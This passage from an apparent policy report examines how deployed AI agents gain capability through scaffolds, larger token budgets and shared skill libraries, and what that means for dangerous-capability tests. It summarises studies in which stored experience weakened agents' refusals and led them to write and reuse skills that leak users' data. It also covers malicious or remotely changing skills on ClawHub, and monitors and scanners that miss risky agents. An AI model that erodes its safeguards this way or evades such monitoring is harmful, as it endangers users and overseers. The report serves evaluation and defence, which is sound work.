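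In the same work, success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, which allows a rough estimate for Tern. AISI's example is a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Tern's budget went from 5 million to 50 million tokens in May, or 3.3 doublings, so at the same rate it would gain about 18 points, or nine tasks. Its score would rise from 20 tasks to 29, one short of the threshold, before counting the effect of any new tool, scaffold or skill.

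The gain from extra tokens, unlike some scaffold gains, has grown with newer models. Older models tended to lose track of their work or get stuck, so extra tokens helped them little. AISI found that the trend in hacking horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper when it measures every model at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A developer that tests every model with the same token budget to keep results comparable may therefore underestimate each new model's capabilities by more than the previous model's.

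A larger token budget does not always help, even for strong models. When METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon on METR's tasks barely changed.

### From ordinary tasks to dangerous ones

Most of these experiments used harmless tasks, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Even within programming, gains transferred unevenly. The scaffold that Zhang and colleagues evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

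Better scaffolds could improve performance more on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones. Only two of METR's 195 tasks in 2024 were about hacking, and METR warned that the small gain it measured might not hold for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 less on those capabilities, which would leave more untapped ability for a good scaffold to bring out.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports improving a hacking agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model. With 12 attempts per exercise, the agent's success on 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. (A rise from 50% to 70% would be a 40% gain.) The computing budget was equivalent to eight hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. The study doesn't isolate gains with unchanged weights,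 because some of the changes tried retrained the model, but it does show that a large gain on simple attacks can require very little computing.

Spending more doesn't help equally with every security task, and it may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with a defensive benchmark in which agents investigate an attack by searching security records. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. Extra spending made no meaningful difference on the defensive benchmark, because agents often used it to run more searches after they had already missed the key piece of evidence.

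The difference probably comes from feedback. An attacker's agent can usually tell whether a break-in worked, and AISI finds that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work. McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't.

By the same reasoning, gains should be smaller in biology, where feedback is slower. The flat scores on HealthBench fit that expectation, but advising patients is very different from growing a pathogen, and none of these experiments included a biological-weapons test. A developer has good grounds to assume that gains on programming benchmarks will carry over to cyberattacks, but it would have to measure any gains in biology directly.

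### How much a thorough test already covers

Developers differ greatly in how much they report doing to draw out a model's abilities during testing. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about their tests by late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described using scaffolds, tools and extra attempts or computing in at least some of their dangerous-capability tests. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned none of these for the models the institute examined. These five companies may have done more than they published, but outsiders can't assume that their scores account for what later enhancements could add.

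For companies that do make the effort, a good scaffold seems to provide much of the improvement that other current scaffolds could. OpenHands matched the result of 80 rounds of self-improvement, and METR's scaffolds performed about as well as two heavily developed commercial products. Both comparisons use average scores, however, which can hide differences in which tasks each scaffold solves.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined the effect of scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research from its code. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would both score 100% if someone could pick the best scaffold for each task. This figure overstates everyday performance because ordinary customers don't know in advance which scaffold to pick, but an attacker working on a private copy of some software can try them all. When testing for dangerous capabilities,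 testers would therefore do better to run several scaffolds and count a task as solved if any of them solves it.

Using several scaffolds would also make comparisons between models more reliable. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models changed with the scaffold. Starace cites another, covering 33 scaffolds, in which the ranking stayed stable, so the question is unsettled. The answer affects the EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, because a model that scores below the reference in the developer's scaffold might score above it in a customer's.

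Tern's developer could have afforded a much better test. Testing three scaffolds with five attempts at each of the 50 tasks would take 750 runs. At AISI's average of $10 a run, this would cost $7,500, about a third of the cost of one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the February test had been done this way, with a limit of 50 million tokens, it would have accounted for the token budget the warehouse company paid for in May, and probably for most of the effect of the scaffold the company wrote in March. It would not have accounted for the 140 skills Tern had by the end of April, because every run would still have started with an empty memory.

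## Experiments with agents that store and share what they learn

Researchers have run many experiments on agents like Tern, which have frozen weights and a growing store of notes. Some agents improved a lot and others got worse. Much of the difference depended on who wrote a skill and whether the agent could check that the skill worked.

### From a finished job to a stored skill

Suppose Tern repairs a label printer that skips every tenth label, and a similar printer fails a month later. Tern can reuse its first repair through the following steps, none of which involves training:

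1. **Attempt.** Tern works on the first printer and leaves a record of its actions and their results.
2. **Feedback.** It finds out whether the repair worked, from a test, a user or its own judgement.
3. **Distil.** A model, often the same one, condenses the record into a short note or a skill.
4. **Store.** The software saves the text in a folder or database outside the model.
5. **Retrieve.** When the second printer fails, the software or the agent picks the entries that look relevant and adds them to the prompt.
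6. **Revise.** If the skill doesn't work this time, a model rewrites it.
7. **Share.** Another agent receives a copy of the file.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the retrieval step as

*y* = π([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

Here *x* is the new task, *M*(*x*) is the set of stored entries retrieved for it, π is the model and *y* is its output. Only the memory, *M*, changes from one task to the next.

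A skill is usually a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes a few scripts. The agent first sees only a short description and opens the rest if it decides the skill applies, so it can keep dozens of skills without filling its context window. The agent may write a bad skill, overlook a good one, or open one and ignore its instructions.

### Skills written by people

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison in this section. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, and each task comes with skills that people wrote and a program that checks the result. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, each of which attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

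On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. A gain of that size on Tern's test would add more than nine tasks out of 50, which is nearly the whole safety margin. But seven tasks is a small sample. The reviewers also rejected any task on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain on ordinary work is probably smaller.

Agents gained less when they were given more material. Pass rates rose 18 points on tasks that came with one skill and about 10 points on tasks with four or more. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, while exhaustive documentation added less than one. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed.

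The agents in *SkillsBench* also had the right skills at hand. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the right skills harder to find, using collections of up to 34,000 skills from which the agent had to retrieve five. Performance dropped substantially as the agents had to choose more of the skills themselves, even when the right ones were available.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

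Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it, and a new session then tried the task with only those skills. Pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the average loss was only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills.

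Part of that loss comes from the set-up. In many of the runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent never opened the skills. In some Claude runs, writing the skills took effort that the task needed. Some skills were also wrong. One replaced a careful procedure for reading vital signs from radar with a script whose checks were too loose to catch its implausible output.

These agents wrote their skills before trying the task, whereas Tern saves a repair after it has worked. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents feedback from their own attempts. Their system, SkillPlumber, starts with a skill the agent wrote in advance. If the attempt fails, a second model labels each instruction in the skill as followed, not followed or not relevant to that run. The next step uses these labels to identify what went wrong, since a wrong instruction needs correcting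 and an ignored one may only need clearer wording. The agent can revise the skill up to five times and stops as soon as an attempt passes.

| Model | Tasks solved with no skill (of 207) | With its first skill | After up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 71 | 134 |

The first skills made almost no difference, so the gain came from revision. Some of that gain was luck, because an agent with several attempts may pass once by chance. To check for luck, Tan and colleagues took the 52 *SkillsBench* tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its first skill and ran them three more times with the final skills. The agent solved 22 tasks per run on average with the revised skills, against 7 with the first skills. In the same test, an older revision method that had seemed to turn 17 failures into passes did hardly better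 than the unrevised skills.

The gain of 15 tasks therefore looks real, but the agents revised each skill on the same task they were later tested on. The result shows that an agent can work out how to do one job and write the method down, but not that it then does better on a different job. The narrower result may be enough for a cyberattack, since an attacker with a private copy of some software only needs a method that works on that software.

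*ReasoningBank* (2025) comes closer to general learning. Its agent stores strategies drawn from failures as well as successes, and the paper reports consistent improvement across its experiments. It also reports that memory and run-time computing reinforce each other, because more attempts give the agent more varied experience to learn from, and the stored strategies guide later attempts. Tern gained a memory in April and ten times the token budget in May, so the joint effect of these changes may exceed the sum of their separate effects.

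There is good evidence, including the gains in *Learning on the Job*, that a single agent can improve without retraining if it gets feedback on whether its work succeeded.

### Thirty rounds of rewriting without feedback

Agents often revise skills with no such check, for instance to shorten them or adapt them to a new project. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated revision. They gave each of six models a skill written by an expert and a one-sentence topic, and told it to find problems and improve the text. Each model rewrote the skill thirty times, starting each time from its latest version, without seeing a task, a result or a judgement. Agents built on the same model then used the rewritten skills.

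On *SkillsBench*, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth. A single benchmark run can be misleading, so Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison for two models. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 39.9% to 26.7% over 16 full runs, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 52.9% to 40.2% over four. On a set of medical calculations, the models did slightly worse with the rewritten skills than with no skill.

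To find out why, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills of its own from the topic alone. They split the expert's skill into items, such as a step, a command or a warning, and counted how many of the ten contained each one. An item found in all ten was something the model would readily have written without the expert, while an item found in none was knowledge that only the expert had supplied.

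After thirty rounds, 84% of the items in the first group survived, compared with 23% in the second. For example, an expert's printer skill might include instructions to restart the print queue and to set an obscure buffer option on older machines. Any model would think of restarting the queue, so the rewrites keep that instruction but gradually drop the one about the buffer option, which may be the only one the agent needed.

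Guo and colleagues then restored only the expert's distinctive items that had been lost, which recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. For two of the models, they also deleted about a quarter of the original skill. Deleting distinctive items lowered scores by 4.6 points on average, while deleting a similar amount of other text made almost no difference. Together, these results are strong evidence that the lost knowledge caused much of the decline.

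The simplest remedy was to keep the expert's wording. Marking the distinctive items and asking the agent to copy them word for word into its plan raised pass rates by 4.8 points over the unmarked skill. Feedback alone may not prevent the loss of detail. Guo and colleagues note that *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which updates an agent's instructions from the results of its work, found the same loss when a model rewrote the whole text, and dealt with it by making small additions instead.

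These results are partly reassuring for a developer, because a library that agents keep rewriting without checks may get less capable over time. They are also worrying, because the most valuable part of a skill written by an expert is what the model would not write by itself, and testers who give the bare model more tokens or more attempts may never get it to produce that part.

### Passing skills to other agents

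A skill is a text file, so any agent that can read it can use it. Tan and colleagues gave two other models the skills that GPT-5.5 had revised, without further changes, and tested them on the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had initially failed.

| Model receiving the skills | Tasks solved with its own first skill (of 52) | With GPT-5.5's revised skills | With skills it revised itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
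| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 | 18 | 22 |

In the tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 26.9% of the *SkillsBench* tasks without skills, far fewer than the 51.5% that GPT-5.5 solved in the same scaffold. With borrowed skills, it still got more than half the benefit it could have got from revising skills itself, without having to make the failed attempts itself. The figures come from one run per task, and both models did slightly better with no skill than with their own first skill, so the true benefit of the borrowed skills is somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

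Sharing a skill works less well when rewriting has removed some of its content. When Guo and colleagues swapped the rewritten skills of GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol, both models still did worse than with the expert's original. Different models tend to lack the same knowledge. On average, 82% of the items that one model never wrote by itself were also items that another model never wrote, so a model given another's skill usually can't fill in what was left out.

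These experiments passed a finished skill from one model to another only once. In Tern's library, 300 agents add skills, load one another's and revise them, so a good result for a single transfer doesn't show that such a group would improve. Tan and colleagues tested one form of pooling, in which a separate model collected strategies from earlier tasks for diagnosing failures and offered them to the agents revising skills on later tasks. Removing this shared collection changed the number of rescued tasks by only one.

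That result is weak evidence against sharing in general, because the collection held advice on fixing skills, and the agents doing the tasks never saw it. The simulated world of *TerraLingua* and the peer-checked groups in Zhuang's experiments are closer to a population of agents, but Zhuang retrained the models and *TerraLingua* did not measure attack skills. So there is fairly good evidence that one agent can use another's skill, but little evidence that a large group of agents with frozen models gets better by sharing.

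### Whether the gains keep compounding

The limited results from these experiments suggest that gains do not compound, as they would if each skill made the next one easier to find. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, one of the older revision methods made most of its repairs in the first round and almost none after the third. SkillPlumber kept making repairs for longer, but it was limited to five rounds. Guo and colleagues mention a four-round side experiment in the benchmark SkillLearnBench, in which agents revised skills from their own runs and accuracy first rose and then fell.

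None of these experiments gave gains much opportunity to compound. SkillPlumber made a separate skill for each task and carried only advice on diagnosing failures and revising skills from earlier tasks to later ones. Four or five rounds is also very few compared with the thousands of jobs a busy agent may finish in the six months between some re-evaluations.

The best sign of compounding comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gained more when improved versions of the agent wrote the later changes than when the original version wrote them all. But it accumulated program code, tested after every change, in a run that lasted two weeks. Developers have no good evidence to show that skill libraries make growth accelerate, or to rule this out over half a year.

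### Changes in safety

What an agent stores can also change which requests it refuses. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, meaning that an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended harm. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs, and tested it before and after with requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests before the repairs and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that produced working harmful code, by the benchmark's measure, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

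Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in web browsing and household tasks. All seven models they tested became more likely to carry out harmful requests after storing experience from harmless jobs. On one set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o complied 37% of the time before and 51% after. When they replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so a longer prompt does not explain the change. Loading more entries increased the effect.

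Their explanation is that experience from successful jobs consists of ways to get things done, with hardly any examples of stopping. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at harm that nobody asks for in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. In their example, a user tells a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save the method as a standard skill. Many jobs later, when someone asks only for the standard scripts, the agent loads the skill and leaks that person's settings too. It would not have done so without the skill.

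One experiment tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method, all on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, then was given three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only its skills. In all 21 combinations the agent wrote unsafe skills, in 19 it loaded them in the new session, and in 15 it did harm there.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmless experience made agents more willing to obey a harmful request. Mao and colleagues instead measured harm done during a harmless job, and agents did much of it only after harmful experience.

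In the two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied most closely, the first three malicious tasks alone raised harm in the new session from 16% to 35%. The share of harmless jobs that the agents completed also rose, from 30% to 55%, so a customer watching only results would have seen an improvement. Checking skills when the agent writes them and again when it loads them cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0% for two methods on one agent, but the agent also completed fewer harmless jobs in the new session. A less strict version avoided most of this loss, with harm at 5.3%.

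*MemEvoBench* (2026) removed the memory instead, and the success rate of attacks fell substantially. An evaluator who tests an agent with an empty memory may therefore overestimate its safeguards as well as underestimate its skill. The developer released Tern's model with ordinary safeguards, which rely partly on refusals, but nobody has checked how often Tern refuses with its 140 skills loaded.

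### Harmful behaviour and dangerous capability

None of these experiments measured a dangerous capability as safety frameworks define the term. The safety benchmarks count how often an agent does something harmful, and the agent can already do most of the tasks at the start. If the rate rises, the agent may have become more willing, more skilled or both.

Zhao and colleagues read through cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the experience had made the agent more inclined to act. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, it had mainly given the agent a modest gain in skill by teaching it the right output format, so that a harmful task that used to fail now succeeded.

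The cybersecurity tasks in *SkillsBench* measure skill more directly, but they cover ordinary professional work such as detecting intrusions. To measure dangerous skills, a developer would run its usual dangerous-capability test twice on a version of the model that rarely refuses, first with an empty memory and then with a library that agents had built up on real jobs. Because the model would rarely refuse in either run, any difference in the results would come mainly from skill.

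### Testing with and without a skill

Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA developed this kind of paired test in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026). The agent attempts the same task twice, once with the skill under test and once without it. The model, tools, files and grading stay the same, as do any other skills that the tested skill depends on. The difference in score is the skill's lift.

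Reading the skills would take less work than testing agents with them, but it is a poor substitute. Kevin and colleagues ran two kinds of document check on 145 skills, one with fixed rules and one with a model as judge, and the two sets of scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.14). Neither check can show whether an agent will find the skill or follow it correctly. In 947 paired runs, skills raised the combined score for results and working methods 73% of the time. In the other 27%, a real, working skill either made no difference to the score or lowered it.

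For a dangerous-capability test, a model's score with the skill matters more than the lift, the amount the skill adds to the score. Kevin and colleagues found that lift can shrink as models improve, because better models need less help, even as their scores keep rising. If the threshold is 30 tasks, a skill that takes a model from 28 to 30 is more urgent than one that takes a weaker model from 10 to 18, because only the first model reaches the threshold.

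A paired test can also detect only changes in behavior that its tasks exercise. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) studied skills for controlling devices such as cameras and locks. For each of four models, they deleted every instruction whose removal did not lower success on permitted tasks. This removed over 94% of the text, and the agents still completed those tasks. They then repeated the requests with one fact changed, for example that a resident had not consented to the camera. Every earlier test had included consent, so the consent rule had appeared unnecessary. Across 108 cases with a changed fact, GPT-5.6-sol took no forbidden actions with the full skills and 43 with the shortened ones.

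Combinations of skills are harder still to measure, and Li and colleagues leave them to future work. Suppose a break-in needs one skill to find a flaw and another to exploit it, and Tern solves 20 tasks with neither skill, 20 with only one, and 25 with both. An evaluator who adds each skill alone to an empty library will measure a lift of zero for both. Removing one skill at a time from the full library would reveal this pair, but it would miss two skills that do the same job, since Tern can still use one when the other is gone.

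Mao and colleagues built nine of their test sequences around a similar problem. In these sequences, a chain of steps collects data, processes it and sends it out, but each later job needs only part of the chain. A reviewer who sees the parts separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

Testing every combination of skills would be too expensive. Tern's 140 skills make 9,730 pairs. At AISI's average of $10 a run, one attempt at each of the 50 tasks with every pair would cost about $4.9 million, and could still miss the break-in, which might need three skills. One attempt at each task with the whole library loaded would cost $500, and would catch skills that work together if the agent finds them. But it could understate the danger, because agents did worse when they had many skills to sort through, and an attacker could load just the few that matter.

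A workable compromise would be to run the test with an empty memory, with the full library, and with a short list of skills that an expert picks for each task. A task would count as solved if the agent succeeds under any of the three conditions. One attempt per task under each condition would take 150 runs and cost about $1,500. The developer would first need a copy of the library, which is on the warehouse company's machines, and would have to repeat the test as the other 300 agents added to the library.

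## Observations of agents in use

Few organisations both record the changes to a working agent and measure their effect. The recruitment firm micro1 does both for Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by video. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed Zara from March to August 2026 and found that its performance changed about as much between recorded releases as it did when a new release was introduced.

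### An interviewer that changed between releases

Zara held between about 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week. Roughly once a fortnight, reviewers watched recordings and scored them on nine aspects, such as the structure of the conversation, delays and frozen video. They scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. Zhang and Esposito also had a log of changes to Zara's code, which included three releases that affected its behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July.

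The raw scores hardly rose at all, because a second reviewer joined in May. On the same batches, this reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations below the first reviewer's. Zhang and Esposito treated each score as a sum:

score = Zara's reliability in that batch + the reviewer's severity + noise

Both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, so the gap between their averages within a batch reflects how strictly each one scores, not a change in Zara. With that gap removed, reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The first reviewer scored every batch, and those scores alone show a similar rise, which supports the correction. A developer that repeats a capability test with different graders could also mistake a difference between graders for a change in the agent, and Zhang and Esposito would count a new version of an AI grader as a different grader.

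The largest shift came around 1 June, seven weeks after the previous release. Someone may have changed a setting that the code log doesn't cover, or the supplier of Zara's underlying model may have updated it without changing its name. The mix of candidates may also have changed, since the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May. The data can't separate these explanations, so some of the shift may not reflect a change in Zara.

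Zhang and Esposito also estimated how long a score stays useful. Reliability typically moved by 0.086 standard deviations a week for reasons not recorded in the release log. If such movements are random, their typical total grows with the square root of time, which gives 0.086 × √5 ≈ 0.19 after five weeks. Uncertainty in the last score brings this to about 0.20, the size of the change across the April release, the largest of the three. After five weeks without a new batch, the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. The 95% interval for the five-week estimate runs from 1 to 21 weeks.

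The square-root rule also assumes gradual change, but Zara's reliability mostly changed in steps. If the late-May step is excluded, there is no clear evidence of drift between releases. Zara's record therefore looks more like a few jumps (*J* in the safety-margin formula) than steady growth (*r*), and jumps are harder for a testing schedule to handle.

The study covers one agent at one firm over five months, and its scores measure how well the agent did a harmless job, so they don't indicate how fast a dangerous capability might grow. The study does show that a fixed checklist can miss a change. In early summer, the reviewers' overall impression of a version of Zara still in development fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the scores on the nine aspects barely changed.

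### Skills from strangers

Zara's owner controlled most of its software, but many agents load skills written by people their owners have never met. ClawHub is the public skill collection for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 skills there in March and 65,175 in June, 91 days later. Growth then slowed from about 350 skills a day to about 130, and the total reached 68,096 in mid-July.

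Published skills also keep changing. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, traced the history of 84,200 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 83% of cases, a skill's next change came within a week of the last. A typical skill is more stable than that figure suggests, because they left out skills with three or fewer recorded versions and a small number of skills that are edited very often account for many of the changes. But a test that uses a copy of a frequently edited skill may be out of date within days. Among the most actively edited skills, about half of the changes were attempts to improve something that already worked.

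In February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub without a security review. OpenClaw's maintainers then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every skill on publication and daily afterwards. ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious and puts a warning on those it flags as suspicious. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in plain language might get through. It later added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for risks such as hidden instructions, and an AI agent that gives a verdict based on all the scanners' results. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) notes that another collection, skills.sh, says it cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill it lists.

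The three scanners seldom flag the same skills. All three flagged only 468 of 67,453 skill versions. OpenClaw reasonably attributes this to the scanners looking for different kinds of risk, but they also seem to miss a lot. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scan results. Of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, an AI-based scanner had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25%, and a scanner that checks for risky code 22%. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly, so they may not hold for the whole collection.

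Users add little scrutiny. In June, 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments, although 85% of those that Xiong and Zhang could read contained signs of powerful functions, such as running commands or connecting to a network.

### The audit of 3,984 skills

The most detailed early audit comes from the security company Snyk (2026), which published its results on 5 February. Of 3,984 skills, 1,467 (36.8%) had at least one security flaw and 534 (13.4%) had a critical one. Snyk's staff confirmed that 76 were malicious, and eight of those were still available when the report came out. In its headline, Snyk calls the 1,467 "malicious payloads", but its own figures contradict this, and many of the flaws were bad practice, such as careless handling of passwords. Snyk also used the report to promote its scanner, so the 76 cases that people checked are better evidence than the larger counts.

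*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a second account of the audit by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives the same main counts. It adds that the team scanned only the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, so the results mostly describe ClawHub. The first account reports that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contain exposed passwords or keys, while the second reports 0.7%. The higher figure may be a copying error, because both accounts also give 10.9% for suspicious downloads.

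Audits from around that time differed widely in the share of skills they found to be malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, came close to Snyk's result. *ASTELD* (2026) reports higher counts from two security companies, Koi Security and Bitdefender.

| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (likely) | 1.9% |
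| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | Over 10,700 | Over 824 | About 8% |

A single publisher may account for much of the difference. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from one ClawHub user who consistently used them to deliver malware. Snyk's total of 76 must exclude most of them. The share of skills an audit finds malicious therefore depends heavily on when the auditors copied the collection and what they counted as malicious.

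All four audits looked mainly for skills that harm the agent's own user, for example by stealing passwords. Dangerous-capability evaluations are about harm to other people, and a skill can help cause such harm without hiding what it does. Tern's skill for checking whether a software flaw is exploitable contains no malware and matches its description, so it would probably pass a scan.

Snyk's audit also found that about 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetch instructions or code from another server while they run, so they can change without a new version appearing in the collection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one from the website Moltbook that runs every few hours and downloads its instructions again each time. Whoever controls that server can change the behaviour of every agent with the skill at once. Even a correct version number may not show which code an agent ran. *SkillLifeBench*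 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where the agent selects a repaired skill but a saved link still runs the old code.

### A search by 950 agents

Deployed agents can also do more when many work together. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 examples and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

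If every agent ran for the full 21 hours, the search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of work for one agent. Anthropic said this type of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. It credited the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Claude's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen group. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had studied these enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for writing and coding. Mestre asked whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or had been guided there partly by the group's work. Anthropic replied that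 it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have discovered the pattern beside it. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Outside scientists called the result interesting but preliminary.

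Nothing public shows that Anthropic used the Copenhagen group's work. But Anthropic's scientists did not describe their exact prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much the agents did by themselves. The case is good evidence that one company can set hundreds of agents to work on a single scientific search. It is weaker evidence that the number of agents made the difference, because no one has published a comparison with a smaller group given the same total time. A developer could make that comparison in a dangerous-capability test by giving one agent and a hundred agents the same total token budget.

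### If familiar attacks get cheaper

Large numbers of agents could also help attackers without inventing new methods. An attacker might combine automated tools with a cheap open model, or with resold access to a closed one, to try known methods on more targets.

If attacks became more common but the methods stayed familiar, that would suggest most attackers were not yet using agents to do things skilled people couldn't. Cheaper attacks would still matter, because an attacker who can afford a hundred times as many attempts will find more of the organisations that neglect good security practice. Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, not on the price of an attack, so a model could contribute to a rise in attacks without reaching a threshold.

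A rise in attacks would also be little help in estimating how fast any particular agent improves. Attacks could increase because the models got better, because people built better tools around old models, or because more people were carrying them out. Any count would include only the attacks that someone noticed.

### Whether monitoring can replace a new test

A developer that can't test every agent could monitor how people use its model, as the EU's Code of Practice already expects. Monitoring covers the agent as customers run it, with their scaffold, skills and servers, which no test in the developer's laboratory does. Monitoring worked fairly well for Zara. Zhang and Esposito also had the firm's support requests as evidence, and complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems.

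For Zara, every interview directly tested the ability the firm wanted to measure. Tern, however, repairs warehouse software, and ten thousand repairs may include no attempted break-in, whether or not Tern could carry one out. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence about its capability. Complaints wouldn't help either, because an intruder whose agent worked well has no reason to contact support, unlike a candidate whose interview froze.

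Monitoring can catch some misuse, but false alarms are a problem when dangerous cases are rare. The AI-based scanner on ClawHub caught 61% of the skills that worried the reviewers and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. Suppose 100,000 businesses run agents on a developer's model and ten of those agents have become dangerous. A monitor as accurate as the scanner would flag about six of the ten, along with about 18,700 harmless agents. Testing every flagged agent once on each of 50 tasks would cost more than $9 million at AISI's average of $10 a run. This is only an illustration, because a monitor of live use may be more or less accurate than a scanner that reads skill files.

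What a developer can see, and what it can do about a bad result, depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can monitor | What it can do after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product | Whole sessions, including the scaffold and tools | Change the product for everyone |
| A business customer's agent | Requests to the model, including any skill text in them | Restrict the model or the account |
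| Downloaded weights | Nothing directly | Warn people and withhold later versions |

The middle row describes Tern. The developer has trouble connecting Tern's separate requests into one job. Resold access would make monitoring even harder, because the person using the account isn't the person named on it.

Monitoring is more useful for deciding what to test. With its customers' permission, a developer could collect the skills that their agents load most often and repeat its dangerous-capability test with those skills installed. For public skills, it could start with download counts. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 1% of ClawHub's skills, about 650 of them, accounted for 21% of downloads. The developer could feasibly test with many of these. Those tests would still miss private libraries such as Tern's, and an attacker will choose a skill that works, however few people have downloaded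 it.

### After the weights are public

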